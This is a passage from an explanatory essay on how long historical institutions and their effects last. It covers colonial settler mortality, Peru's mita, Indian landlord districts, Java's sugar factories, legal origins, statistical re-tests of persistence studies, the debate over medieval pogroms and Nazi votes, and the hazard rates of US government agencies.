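Their main answer was to cap mortality rates at 250 per 1,000 a year, which a leading military statistician of the time had given as the maximum in the unhealthiest places. The cap fits the theory, because someone who refuses to go where a quarter of settlers die each year would also refuse if half died. With the cap, the effect of log mortality on institutions strengthens from −0.61 to −0.94, and the estimated effect of institutions on income falls slightly to 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.19). The result also holds in Albouy's sample of 28 countries. Without the cap, the result in that sample is weak, largely because of Gambia, which had a very high death rate but a favourable score for its institutions. *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2011)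 reports similar results with caps of 100, 350 and 400.

The cap resolves part of the dispute, because all three rates from Mali exceed 250 and it no longer matters which country received which. But Uganda still has the same rate as western Mali in the capped data, and the cap doesn't change the Latin American rates, which are all below 250. Albouy points out that the doubtful gap between Argentina and the United States matters more once the cap has removed much of the variation within Africa. The original researchers also concede that some of their uncapped estimates are imprecise. When they adjust for both continent and latitude, the confidence interval has no upper limit. Even with the cap, they find the results less robust in Albouy's smallest sample if they accept his classification of campaigns.

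On balance, it is plausible that places deadly to Europeans ended up with less secure property, but how much this affected income is very uncertain. Better mortality data would not remove every doubt. Albouy notes that settlers in North America brought "their entire civilization" and not only their property law. If their schooling or trading connections also made those countries richer, mortality affected income by routes other than institutions, and the calculation overstates the effect of institutions.

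Even if the estimate is right, it does not show that any particular rule survived, because the researchers compared two broad ratings made for different dates and on different scales. Their historical examples include rules that ended and came back. Guatemala reintroduced forced labour for coffee growing after independence and kept it until 1945. In a survival study, this would have to count as a new start. Arroyo Abad and Maurer (2021), in *History Never Really Says Goodbye*, criticise several leading persistence studies for overlooking such changes and for compressing the history between a distant cause and a modern outcome. A general tendency for governments to respect or ignore property seems to have lasted, which makes this a case of path-dependent change more than of stasis.

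### Forced mining labour in Peru

Studying a single rule can show more precisely what lasted. From 1573 until Spain abolished it in 1812, the Spanish colonial government ran a forced labour system called the mita in what are now Peru and Bolivia. More than 200 indigenous communities had to send a seventh of their adult men to work in the silver mines of Potosí and the mercury mines of Huancavelica. Melissa Dell's *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010) examines whether the districts that had supplied the workers were still poorer two centuries later.

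Dell used a regression discontinuity design, which compares places just inside a boundary with places just outside it. A comparison with the rest of Peru would be misleading, because the mita districts lay in the highlands, which might have been poor anyway. Altitude and distance from the coast change gradually across the Andes, so they should differ little between neighbouring districts, but the labour obligation changed abruptly at the boundary. If living standards also change abruptly there, the mita is a likely cause.

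Suppose average consumption is 100 in districts 50 kilometres outside the boundary and 60 in districts 50 kilometres inside it. Some of that gap may come from altitude. As the researcher compares districts closer to the boundary, the averages might approach 90 outside and 70 inside. The remaining gap of 20 is the estimate of the boundary's effect.

The method fails if something else also changes at the boundary. Spanish officials might have drawn the boundary around communities that were already poorer. Dell concentrated on a stretch where the land on both sides is similar, and found that Spain had collected similar taxes on both sides just before the mita began. This makes an earlier difference in wealth less likely. But neighbouring districts resemble each other for many reasons, which can make results of this kind look more certain than they are.

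Melissa Dell found that the mita, a forced-labor system in colonial Peru and Bolivia, lowered household consumption today by about 25% in the districts subject to it and raised the share of children with stunted growth by about 6 percentage points.

Dell's explanation for why these effects outlasted the labour system, which ended in 1812, starts with land. Spain discouraged large estates, called haciendas, inside the mita area because landowners would have competed with the mines for workers. More haciendas developed outside it. Their owners exploited peasants too, but they had secure titles and enough political influence to get roads built to their land. Inside the old boundary, peasant communities often lacked enforceable titles. The former mita districts still have fewer roads, and more of their people farm mainly to feed themselves.

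Peru broke up the haciendas in a land reform that began in 1969, so they cannot directly explain the present harm either. Roads outlast the influence that got them built, and a farmer without a road has little reason to grow crops for a distant market. The harm therefore seems to have passed from the labour system to land ownership and then to roads.

The mita lasted 239 years, and its effects were still measurable about two centuries after it ended. Abolishing a harmful rule may therefore leave most of its damage in place unless someone also builds what the rule kept people from building.

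### Landlords in India and sugar factories in Java

British India offers a similar comparison on a larger scale. The colonial government depended on land taxes and collected them differently in different areas. In much of the north-east, landlords paid the tax and could take what they chose from the peasants. In much of the south and west, the government collected from individual cultivators, while in other areas it held villages jointly responsible. Independent India abolished the landlords' role in the early 1950s.

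Abhijit Banerjee and Lakshmi Iyer (2005) found in *History, Institutions, and Economic Performance* that, after independence, former landlord districts had lower crop yields, used less irrigation and fertiliser, and had fewer schools and health facilities than other districts.

The British might have chosen landlords for places that were already less promising. To address this, Banerjee and Iyer used the date Britain took control of each district as an instrument, much like mortality in the settler study. The date is related to the use of landlords because officials' opinions about them changed over time, and in areas conquered between about 1820 and the mid-1850s, officials mostly dealt with cultivators or villages. The instrument is valid only if districts conquered in those decades did not differ from the rest in other ways that matter for farming today.

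The gap in yields opened mainly after the mid-1960s, more than a decade after the landlord system had ended. The government was then promoting the new seeds and fertilisers of the Green Revolution, and the former landlord districts benefited less. Banerjee and Iyer suggest that a history of conflict between landlords and peasants made it harder for people there to work together for public services. They have less direct evidence for this explanation than for the gap itself.

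This timing makes it hard to judge whether an abolished institution still matters. A researcher who compared yields in 1960 might have concluded that the landlord system had little lasting effect on farming. The difference became visible only when a new opportunity arrived that some districts were better prepared to use. Such an effect has no simple half-life, because it may be absent for years and then grow.

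In Java, an exploitative colonial system left some places better off than others nearby. From the 1830s, the Dutch colonial government forced peasants to grow export crops under the Cultivation System. Villages around each sugar factory had to set aside land for cane and supply labour. The government phased the system out from about 1870.

Melissa Dell and Benjamin Olken (2020), in *The Development Effects of the Extractive Colonial Economy*, compared the areas around the old factories with areas around sites where the Dutch could equally well have built one. A factory needed a river to power its machinery, enough land suitable for cane, and some distance from the next factory. The Dutch never used many of the sites that met these requirements. The areas near the real factories are now richer, more industrialised and better educated than those around the unused sites, and they have better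 roads and railways.

Dell and Olken also compared villages on either side of the boundary of each factory's supply area. The villages that had to grow cane have more commonly owned land and more schools today. The factories needed transport, which other businesses could also use. Once workers and firms had gathered in a place, others had a reason to join them. These increasing returns could preserve the advantage after the sugar industry collapsed in the 1930s.

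The results show that the purpose of an institution is a poor guide to its later effects. Both the mita and the sugar system forced people to work for a colonial power, but the mita took workers away to distant mines, whereas the sugar system put factories and railways where the workers lived. This does not mean that forced cultivation was good for the Javanese. The results compare places within a colony that the Dutch exploited as a whole, so they cannot show what Java would have been like without Dutch rule. They also leave out what the peasants suffered at the time.

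### Legal origins

Colonial rules in Peru, India and Java ended, but some of their effects remained. Inherited law seems more likely to be a case where the rule itself persists. Legal scholars commonly group national legal systems into families, including common law and civil law. Common law developed in England and treats judges' past decisions as a major source of law. Civil law relies more on comprehensive codes, and its French version took shape under Napoleon. Britain took its law to its colonies. French law spread by conquest, including to parts of Germany, and reached Latin America through Spain and Portugal, which had imitated it. France's civil code of 1804 is still in force, although legislators have rewritten large parts of it.

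In *Law and Finance* (1998), Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued that this inheritance still affects how well countries protect investors. They scored the law of 49 countries on six rights that protect small shareholders against company directors, such as the right to vote by post. Common-law countries averaged 4.0 out of 6, compared with 2.3 for French civil-law countries. In related work, the same economists found that common-law countries also had larger stock markets. They reasoned that people are more willing to buy shares when the law stops insiders from taking the profits.

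Most countries received their legal family from a coloniser or conqueror, so modern stock markets can't have caused it. But empires brought much else with their law, and they did not choose their colonies at random. Acemoglu and colleagues found that former British colonies in their sample scored somewhat better on protection against expropriation, but the advantage was much smaller once they adjusted for settler mortality. They concluded that Britain had colonised more of the places where Europeans could settle. French legal origin was associated with a protection score about 0.7 points lower, but its overall association with income, after the same adjustment, was slightly positive.

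Holger Spamann (2010), in *The "Antidirector Rights Index" Revisited*, also rechecked the shareholder-rights scores against the laws in force at the time and corrected them for 33 of 46 countries. The correlation between the old and corrected scores was only 0.53. With the corrected scores, he could not confirm the earlier findings that common-law countries protected shareholders better and that the index predicted the size of stock markets.

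This is a more basic problem than a disagreement about statistical method, because over a hundred articles had used the original index, but it doesn't refute every version of the theory. In *The Law and Economics of Self-Dealing*, Simeon Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2008) built a new measure of how well the law prevents insiders from enriching themselves at a company's expense, and again found stronger protection in common-law countries. Support for the theory therefore depends on which legal rules researchers count and how they code them.

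History provides another test. A country's legal family hardly changes, so if it determined financial development, countries should keep roughly the same ranking over time. Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales (2003), in *The Great Reversals*, collected financial data for the twentieth century and found large changes. The value of each country's stock market as a share of its annual output shows how far the positions of France and the United States moved:

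| Country | 1913 | 1980 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France (civil law) | 78% | 9% | 117% |
| United States (common law) | 39% | 46% | 152% |

Relative to the size of each country's economy, the French stock market was twice as large as the American one in 1913 and a fifth as large in 1980. By 1999 it had closed much of the gap. France had a civil-law system throughout. Researchers who looked only at the late twentieth century could easily have mistaken a temporary difference for a long-standing one.

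Rajan and Zingales attribute the changes to the interests of established firms. These firms can pay for investment from their own profits, so they may oppose financial markets that would fund their competitors. When a country opens to foreign trade and capital, established firms face competition anyway and have less to gain from keeping finance underdeveloped. Many countries closed themselves off between the world wars and reopened only decades later, which fits the decline and recovery in the data. This account resembles the explanation that institutions persist because of elite power, but here the elite's incentives change with the world economy.

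La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2008) defend the legal theory in *The Economic Consequences of Legal Origins* by suggesting that the legal families embody different ways of dealing with social problems. After the depression and the wars, civil-law governments turned more readily to state control, while common-law governments relied more on markets. Inherited legal systems could therefore have had little effect on finance in 1913 and a large one in 1980. This explanation may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any change in the rankings could count as a response to some shock. Accepting it also means giving up the simpler claim that the common law keeps a country financially ahead.

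The broad legal families have clearly persisted, and so have some of their codes and ways of training judges. Shareholder protection is much less fixed, since a legislature can change it with an ordinary statute without leaving the civil-law or common-law family. The ranking of countries by stock market size did not persist even through the twentieth century.

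## Which long-run findings survive statistical checks

Researchers usually judge whether a result could be due to chance by its t-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. If two things are unrelated and the observations are independent, a t-statistic beyond 2 in either direction turns up about 5% of the time, and one beyond 4 almost never. Persistence studies routinely report values of 4 or 5, but most of them compare towns, districts or countries, which are not independent observations.

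### Why neighbours inflate the results

Places close together tend to share a climate, a religion and trade routes, so they resembled each other in the past and still do. Suppose a country has four valleys with 25 villages each, and a colonial government once taxed two of the valleys heavily. Today all 50 villages in the taxed valleys are poorer than all 50 in the others. If each village's wealth were independent of its neighbours' wealth, the odds against this by chance would be about 10<sup>29</sup> to one. But if wealth differs only between valleys, the researcher has four observations. There are six ways to pick two valleys out of four, so the taxed valleys would be the two poorest one time in six even if the tax had no lasting effect.

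Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, simulated a less extreme case. They scattered 250 imaginary towns across a square and gave each a "historical" and a "modern" value. They generated the two sets of values separately, so the past had no effect on the present. Within each set, nearby towns had similar values, with a correlation of about 0.44 between towns a tenth of the square's width apart. They then used a standard method that ignores location to test for a relationship between the two sets, and repeated this many times.

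| Size of the t-statistic | Share of runs | Share expected with independent towns |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 38% | 5% |
| Above 3 | 21% | 0.3% |
| Above 4 | 8% | under 0.01% |

When neighbouring towns are this similar, the average of 250 towns is about as reliable as the average of 12 independent ones. A t-statistic would have to reach 4.4, rather than 2, to be significant at the 5% level. The usual corrections help but are often too weak. For example, grouping the towns into 36 districts still leaves neighbouring districts similar.

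Broad geographical trends, which the simulation left out, make the problem worse. Many things in Italy change gradually from north to south, so any two of them may be strongly correlated even if neither affected the other.

### Thirty studies re-tested

Conley and Kelly took one main regression from each of 30 persistence studies in leading journals. They first added simple controls for location, such as latitude and world region, and otherwise kept each study's method. In their table, 10 of the 30 results are no longer significant at the 5% level, although they give the number as 11 in their introduction.

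They also ran placebo tests on the 24 studies whose historical variable was suitable. They replaced the real variable with computer-generated noise that had a similar geographical pattern and checked how often the original method found a "significant" effect. A sound method should find one in about 5% of runs. Only three of the 24 studies stayed below 10%.

Their full procedure removes broad geographical patterns with a flexible set of location variables. It then divides the map into a few large regions, usually four, and treats only the regions as independent of each other. With it, two of the 30 results are significant at the 5% level and two more at the 10% level. The table shows six of the 30. Each figure is a p-value, the probability of finding a relationship at least this strong if none exists.

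| Historical cause and later outcome | Original method | With simple location controls | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settler mortality and property rights | <0.001 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| The Peruvian mita and household consumption | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Common law and creditor rights | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.11 |
| Medieval pogroms and the Nazi vote | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.07 |
| Unstable climate and the importance of tradition | 0.011 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
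| The Spanish Inquisition and income | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.03 |

Conley and Kelly stress that these figures do not rule out the other 26 effects. The data may contain too little information to measure them. With four regions, a t-statistic has to exceed 3.2 to be significant at the 5% level, so the procedure will miss many real but moderate effects. Location controls can also remove part of a true effect. If disease shaped colonial institutions and disease follows climate, then adjusting for geography removes some of the differences the theory is about. Conley and Kelly also tested only one regression per paper, and others in the same paper may hold up better.

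Even which findings survive depends on the method. When Conley and Kelly estimated each effect separately by region and compared the results, the Inquisition finding was no longer significant. Two findings that had previously failed, on tsetse flies in Africa and saints' day festivals in Mexico, now passed. A single test is therefore not enough to decide which results to accept and which to reject.

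The estimates also vary widely between regions. In 18 of the 27 studies that Conley and Kelly could divide into regions, at least one region had an effect in the opposite direction to the whole sample. In one study, every region did. These estimates leave out most of the original control variables, which may explain some of the reversals, but others may be genuine. Bisin and Moro (2020), in *LATE for History*, argue that the effect of an institution probably differs from place to place, and that a study may measure it only where the historical cause changed which institution people adopted. On this view, a finding can be correct for some places and still be a poor guide to others.

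### Comparing neighbours and families

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing places that are alike. Boundary studies, such as the mita study, do this, but districts on the same side of a border still resemble each other. If one stretch of the border separates a fertile valley from a barren plateau, dozens of villages will show the same gap for a reason unrelated to the border's history. Kelly (2020), in *Understanding Persistence*, checked 25 studies and found that controlling for geographical trends typically reduced the effects by more than half. Studies designed to isolate a cause tended to do no better than simple regressions.

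Studies of immigrants' children compare people who grew up in the same country but whose parents came from different ones. These people share the same courts, schools and climate, so a remaining difference that matches their ancestors' history probably came through the family. *Persistence: A Critical Review*, which re-examines seven papers and appears on the website of the book *What We Owe the Future*, treats this comparison as the best available test of whether parents transmit a trait. The comparison cannot separate upbringing from genetic inheritance, and it provides no evidence about effects that work through roads or land titles.

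The review rates one of the seven correlations as strong, the link between long exposure to the medieval Western Church and individualism today. The proposed explanation is that the Church broke up extended kin groups. Conley and Kelly tested the comparison of kinship and individualism across 85 countries in the paper that reported this link, and got a p-value of 0.28. They did not test the paper's study of immigrants' children. Overall, the review finds moderate evidence that events can affect people's descendants many generations later.

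### Medieval pogroms and Nazi votes

When the Black Death reached Germany in the late 1340s, people in many towns accused Jews of poisoning the wells and murdered them. In *Persecution Perpetuated*, Voigtländer and Voth (2012) used these pogroms as a sign of medieval anti-Semitism and followed 325 towns into the twentieth century. Compared with towns that had not had a pogrom, the Nazi Party's 1928 vote share was 1.5 times as high in towns that had, and attacks on Jews in the 1920s were six times as likely.

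The attacks were rare, so the sixfold difference rests on very few cases. History News Network's *Hate Over the Very Long Term* gives the counts for a slightly smaller sample. There were attacks in 18 of 215 towns with a medieval pogrom (8.4%) and in 1 of 79 towns without one (1.3%). If the attacks had nothing to do with the pogroms and the towns were independent, the chance of so few attacks in the second group would be about 2%. One more town with an attack in that group would have cut the ratio from more than six to about three.

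Guinnane and Hoffman (2025), in *Persistence and Historical Evidence*, argue that a few unusual towns produced the result for the Nazi vote. The original analysis fitted 16 towns especially badly, and 14 of them were in Bavaria. When Guinnane and Hoffman re-estimated the effect on the median vote share instead of the average, it fell from 1.4 percentage points to 0.3 and was no longer significant.

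Voigtländer and Voth repeated their analysis without Bavaria in *Reply to Guinnane and Hoffman*, which answers a 2023 version of the critique. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Outcome | All towns | Without Bavaria |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on Jews in the 1920s | 0.061 (0.023) | 0.046 (0.029) |
| Nazi vote, 1928 | 0.014 (0.006) | 0.007 (0.004) |
| Vote for the far-right DVFP, 1924 | 0.015 (0.011) | 0.013 (0.007) |
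| Deportations of Jews | 0.142 (0.071) | 0.162 (0.077) |
| Letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* | 0.369 (0.144) | 0.373 (0.136) |
| Synagogues damaged or destroyed, 1938 | 0.124 (0.052) | 0.135 (0.059) |

Voigtländer and Voth call the two sets of results near-identical. This is fair for the last three rows, but the effect on the Nazi vote falls by half. They rightly point out that leaving out more than 70 towns makes any estimate less precise, and that a result can lose significance even if it changes no more than chance would explain. Even so, the evidence about voting depends heavily on one state.

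Testing more outcomes also raises the chance of a false positive. If a researcher tests six unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant by accident is 1 − 0.95<sup>6</sup>, or about 26%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, each outcome would need a p-value below about 0.009. *Persistence: A Critical Review* applied a correction of this kind and found that only one outcome remained significant. Judging by the published estimates, this was the attacks of the 1920s, one of the two results that weaken without Bavaria. The correction is too strict if the outcomes tend to occur together, and all six estimates do point the same way.

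The two sides also disagree about deportations. Guinnane and Hoffman removed the number of Jewish residents from the calculation because the town's population and Jewish percentage were already included. The estimated effect barely changed, but its standard error nearly doubled. Voigtländer and Voth seem right to keep the number, since it determines how many people the Nazis could deport. When Voigtländer and Voth removed the percentage instead, the effect became slightly stronger.

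The attacks on synagogues in November 1938 are the strongest part of the case. Attackers damaged or destroyed synagogues in 94% of the towns with a medieval pogrom and 79% of the others. Guinnane and Hoffman accept that this relationship is statistically robust but dispute its historical interpretation. They think lasting regional differences in politics and religion are a more promising explanation for the results as a whole. This would still be persistence, but of regional politics and religion rather than of each town's hatred of Jews.

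Comparing neighbouring towns helps separate these explanations, because neighbours usually belong to the same region. Voigtländer and Voth (2026), in *Persistence Perpetuated, Response to Joseph Francis*, report that such comparisons still show highly significant effects. Francis had used large language models to recode their historical sources and concluded that doubtful coding choices drove the results. They say the recoding changed about 8% of the entries, overturned none of their conclusions, and contained many linguistic and historical mistakes. Overall, the evidence makes some local link between medieval and modern violence plausible, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that the pogroms predict where people voted for the Nazis.

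### The centuries in between

A persistence study needs data from only two dates, such as 1349 and 1928, so a researcher can skip everything in between. Arroyo Abad and Maurer criticise this compression of history and call the institutional changes that such studies miss "anti-persistence". They also find that some leading studies describe only vaguely how the past influenced the present.

Some arithmetic shows why the gap matters. On a scale where 1 would be a perfect correlation, *Persistence: A Critical Review* puts the link between medieval pogroms and later violence at 0.11. There were about 23 generations between the two. If each generation learned its attitudes only from the one before, and a fraction *r* of the correlation survived each step, then

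*r*<sup>23</sup> = 0.11, so *r* ≈ 0.91

Parents would have had to pass on local differences in anti-Semitism with very little loss for almost six centuries. If a fifth of the correlation had disappeared in each generation, less than 1% of it would have been left by 1928. The pogroms are an imperfect measure of medieval attitudes, so the true correlation may be higher than 0.11, and parents would then have had to pass on these differences with even less loss.

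Local customs and images may have renewed the hatred over the centuries. Voigtländer and Voth mention anti-Semitic carvings on churches and passion plays that blamed Jews for the death of Jesus. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated its 1337 attack on the Jewish community every year until 1968. A custom like this could sustain a belief even if parents passed it on poorly, and ending the custom might then end the belief. To test this, historians would have to check whether such customs were more common in the pogrom towns at several dates between the fourteenth century and the twentieth.

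The missing centuries also make it hard to estimate a half-life. With data from only two dates, a trait that declined steadily looks the same as one that disappeared and later returned, or one that stayed hidden until a crisis revived it. *Persistence: A Critical Review* concludes that nobody yet knows whether long-run effects usually fade, stay constant or grow.

### Where persistence fails

Voigtländer and Voth found that the link between medieval and modern anti-Semitism was weaker in the cities of the Hanseatic League (a network of trading towns in northern Germany), in southern cities that were open to trade, and in cities that grew rapidly after 1750. Most towns in their sample were small and received few newcomers, so local beliefs were rarely challenged. Hostility to outsiders hurt business in trading cities, and many residents of the growing cities had no ancestors there in 1349.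 These explanations are reasonable, but *Persistence: A Critical Review* warns that the comparisons between types of town probably include too few cases to be reliable.

Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, propose a more general condition. Tradition is a good guide when people face the same circumstances as their ancestors. Suppose a farmer can plant on the date her grandparents used, which works if the climate has not changed, or experiment and find the right date seven times in ten. She does better to follow tradition if the climate stays the same in nine generations out of ten, but to experiment if it stays the same in only five. Giuliano and Nunn found that people whose ancestors' climate varied more from one generation to the next care less about tradition today.

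If the finding about climate instability is right, old rules should be easiest to replace in societies with long experience of changing conditions. But the statistical support is fragile. In Conley and Kelly's re-test of 72 countries, the result was close to significance under the full procedure but far from it with simple controls for latitude and world region. Those two controls account for 57% of the variation in climate instability between countries, so the effect of an unstable climate is hard to separate from the effects of other differences between regions.

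## How long agencies, constitutions and states last

Historians usually know roughly when an agency, constitution or state began and ended, so researchers can estimate the risk of ending year by year. They can't do this for a belief or rule recorded at only two dates, because the data don't show what happened in between.

### Two counts of American agencies

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, compared the organisations inside the US executive departments in 1923 with those of 1973. Of the 175 he identified for 1923, 27 no longer existed in 1973. Other writers report this result differently. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, give the share as 15% (27 of 175). Lewis divides the 27 by 421, but that total must include agencies that began after 1923. Glor (2013), in *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative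 organisations?*, gives 27%, apparently mistaking the number of endings for a percentage.

If 148 of 175 agencies survive for fifty years, the yearly hazard is −ln(148/175)/50, or about 0.3%, and the half-life is about 200 years. Lewis's data give a much higher hazard. Of the 426 agencies in his study, all started between 1946 and 1997, 251 had ended by the end of 1997. That is 59%, the figure in Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis's abstract gives 62%. His data cover 6,550 agency-years, so the hazard is 251/6,550, or 3.8% a year, and the half-life is 18 years.

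Part of this elevenfold gap comes from the short-lived agencies that Kaufman's two lists miss. If agencies open at a steady pace for *T* years and all face the same hazard *h*, the share still open at the end is

(1 − exp(−*hT*)) / (*hT*)

With Lewis's hazard and *T* = 50, this comes to 45%, so more than half of the new agencies would have ended without appearing on either list.

The missing agencies don't explain why the agencies of 1923 lasted so well. Those agencies had already survived their early years, and Boin and colleagues add that many of them carried out core functions of the state. Kaufman also defined an ending more strictly than Lewis did. According to Glor, Kaufman required an organisation to disappear with all its components, while Lewis also counted agencies that lost their identity but passed on staff and functions. *Organizational Demography* describes a still broader view,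 on which even a new name can end an agency. On this view, the Dutch air traffic control body ended in its previous form when the government renamed it in 1998, although the organisation carried on.

Glor collected counts from other countries as well. She divides the share of organisations that ended by the length of the study, which makes the risk look too low because most organisations did not exist for the whole period. For Lewis's agencies this method gives 1.2% a year instead of 3.8%. Solving the steady-pace formula for *h* gives a better estimate, though still a rough one:

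| Organisations | Began | Ended | Rough yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies, 1946–1997 | 426 | 251 | 4.1% |
| Irish agencies, 1922–2009 | 336 | 228 | 3.4% |
| Canadian federal departments, 1867–2010 | 117 | 85 | 2.5% |
| German federal agencies, 1949–2006 | 140 | 22 | 0.6% |

The American estimate is close to the 3.8% obtained by counting agency-years, which suggests the method is adequate for a comparison this coarse. Germany stands out, but some of the difference between it and Ireland comes from how researchers defined the end of an agency. The German researchers counted an agency as ended only if it vanished from a national directory, changed both its name and its location, or became private. The Irish count included mergers, splits and transfers to local government.

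### What remains when an agency closes

Government organisations usually end by being reorganised. By Glor's count, Norway's government ended 24 ministries between 1947 and 2010. It disbanded one and merged, split, absorbed or reorganised the other 23. Glor also cites a study by Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood of 2,245 changes to US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Outright terminations made up 14% of the changes, and successions, in which a new organisation replaced the old one, made up another 49%. Counting both gives more than four times as many endings as counting terminations alone.

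In October 1994 the US agriculture secretary abolished the Agricultural Stabilization and Conservation Service with a memorandum. The Consolidated Farm Service Agency took over its functions, according to the U.S. Government's official manual. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary told Congress in 1996 that most of her department's programmes would likewise continue if Congress abolished the department. She cited a study of an earlier proposal that expected savings of only $3.5 million, from removing her own office and staff, Carpenter and Lewis report. O'Leary had an obvious interest in making this argument, but it fits the record of other agencies.

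The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled US airline fares and routes, is an exception. Congress decided in 1978 to end that control. The United States Government Manual's *History of Agency Organizational Changes* (2020) shows that the board's functions ended or moved elsewhere in three stages, at the end of 1981 and the start of 1983 and 1985. Most of what remained went to the Secretary of Transportation, and the board closed. If Congress had closed the board first and given its powers over fares to another office, passengers might have noticed little.

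Lewis argues that reorganisations still matter, because an agency's place in government determines which politicians can influence it. A new host may enforce the same law less strictly or spend the same budget on other things. But the hazard for agencies' objectives must be lower than the 3.8% hazard for the agencies themselves, and none of these studies measures it.

### What puts an agency at risk

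Lewis estimated how various circumstances change an agency's hazard. In his model, a coefficient *b* multiplies the hazard by exp(*b*). For example, the coefficient for a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency began is 0.52, which multiplies the hazard by about 1.7, an increase of roughly two thirds.

| Circumstance | Coefficient | Hazard multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
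| Founders designed the agency to be temporary | 1.30 | 3.7 |
| The country is at war | 0.96 | 2.6 |
| The same party holds the presidency and Congress | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| Opposing president | 0.52 | 1.7 |
| Agency has its own line in the budget | −0.14 | 0.9 |
| Congress created the agency by statute | −0.73 | 0.5 |

All of these effects are statistically significant except the one for a budget line, which Lewis used as a sign of an agency's size.

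An agency is more likely to be ended under an opposing president, but it usually survives. Suppose an agency has a 2% chance of ending each year under a friendly president, which adds up to 15% over eight years. Under an opposing president, the yearly chance rises to about 3.3%, and the eight-year chance to 23%. The agency would still be more likely than not to outlast two opposing presidents who each served eight years.

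The effect of single-party control fits the idea of veto points. When different parties hold the presidency and Congress, an agency's defenders probably control at least one of them and can block its abolition. Creating an agency by statute protects it in a similar way, since a president can undo an executive order alone but needs Congress to repeal a law. However, Congress may reserve statutes for agencies with broad support, and that support would then explain part of their durability.

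Lewis attributes the effect of war to presidents reorganising the government to mobilise. This is plausible for the Korean War, but 11 of the 16 years he classes as wartime are from 1965 to 1975, when Presidents Johnson and Nixon were also reorganising domestic policy. For instance, the government set up a Council on Economic Policy in 1973 and merged it into an Economic Policy Board a year later, changes that had little to do with fighting in Vietnam.

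Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were less likely to end when the deficit was high, even though politicians usually justify closures as a way to save money. Closing an agency costs money at first, because the government has to pay off or relocate staff and may have to buy legislators' support with spending elsewhere. A government short of money may be unable to cover these initial costs, even if the closure would save money later.

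Founders sometimes try to protect an agency from future politicians by giving its heads fixed terms or placing it outside the departments. *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2019) notes that scholars tend to assume such "hardwiring" lasts, but that the closures of the Civil Aeronautics Board and the Interstate Commerce Commission cast doubt on this. Two closures don't refute the assumption, and in later work, summarised by Boin and colleagues, Lewis found that agencies with these protections did face a significantly lower risk of closure.

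### Young and old agencies

Political scientists have disagreed about how an agency's risk of termination should change with age. Some expect the risk to fall from the start as the agency gradually gains allies. Others expect it to start low, because founders protect their agencies well, and to rise as the founding coalition breaks up. Carpenter and Lewis proposed that politicians need time to learn whether a new agency is any good, which would explain their finding that the risk peaks at about five years.

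A simplified version of their reasoning shows how the peak arises. Let half of all new agencies be sound, with an average of one scandal every ten years, and the other half unsound, with three. Politicians can't tell them apart, and because closing an agency is costly, they do so only once they are at least 80% sure that it is unsound. After *n* scandals in *t* years, the odds that an agency is unsound are

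3<sup>*n*</sup> × exp(−0.2*t*)

The first factor reflects that scandals are three times as frequent in unsound agencies, and the second that time without scandals is evidence that an agency is sound. An agency with one scandal in its first year has a 71% probability of being unsound, so politicians wait. A second scandal by the end of year two raises the probability to 86%, and they close the agency. Two scandals in five years give only 77%, so an agency that reaches that age can survive a second scandal. The risk of closure therefore starts near zero, rises as more agencies have had a first scandal, and later falls as politicians come to trust the survivors somewhat more.

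The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the reasoning behind it. Lewis had examined nearly the same data in 2002 and found them inconclusive about the shape of the hazard. Glor notes that Carpenter and Lewis's fitted models tend to overestimate the risk early and underestimate it later, which suggests the real decline with age is gentler.

The hazard fell more sharply with age among the agencies of the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Great Depression. Boin and colleagues followed 63 organisations that the federal government set up between 1933 and 1936, including the Tennessee Valley Authority and the Securities and Exchange Commission. About 54% lasted no more than 12 years, but 16 still existed in 2007. These figures imply a hazard of about 6.5% a year in the first 12 years and about 1% a year after that.

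Some of these agencies closed because they had finished their work. Eight of them provided emergency relief, and these lasted about eight years on average, compared with 31 years for the rest. Partisan hostility does little to explain the closures. Of the agencies that closed, 83% closed while Democrats held both the presidency and Congress, and the Reagan administration, which had promised to shrink the bureaucracy, closed none. Political turnover may matter less for agencies that a dominant party set up in a hurry and later reorganised.

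Boin and colleagues also found that the effects of an agency's design changed with its age. In their fuller model, having a board or commission instead of a single head multiplies the hazard by

exp(3.447 − 1.851 ln *t*)

where *t* is the agency's age in years. At two years, a board makes an agency almost nine times as likely to close. The effect disappears at about six and a half years, and by twenty years the board reduces the risk to roughly an eighth. An agency outside the existing bureaucracy follows a similar course, with the change at about five and a half years. A young agency without a parent department or a single strong leader might lack defenders, while an older one might benefit from being harder to control.

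These estimates come from only 47 closures, so their size is very uncertain. The results for distance from the president also depend on how the researchers measured it. On a five-step scale, distance raised the risk of closure at first and lowered it after about four years. With a simpler measure the pattern was reversed, and the change came after about 14 years, so neither result is a reliable basis for designing an agency.

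Eleven of the New Deal organisations began with an expiry date, but the researchers found no clear link between having one and how long an organisation lasted. Eleven cases may be too few to reveal an effect, especially since Lewis found a large one for temporary agencies. Boin and colleagues suggest that a deadline might help an agency survive, because opponents see no reason to attack something that is due to close anyway, and the staff can use the time to make themselves indispensable.

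### American closures since 2025

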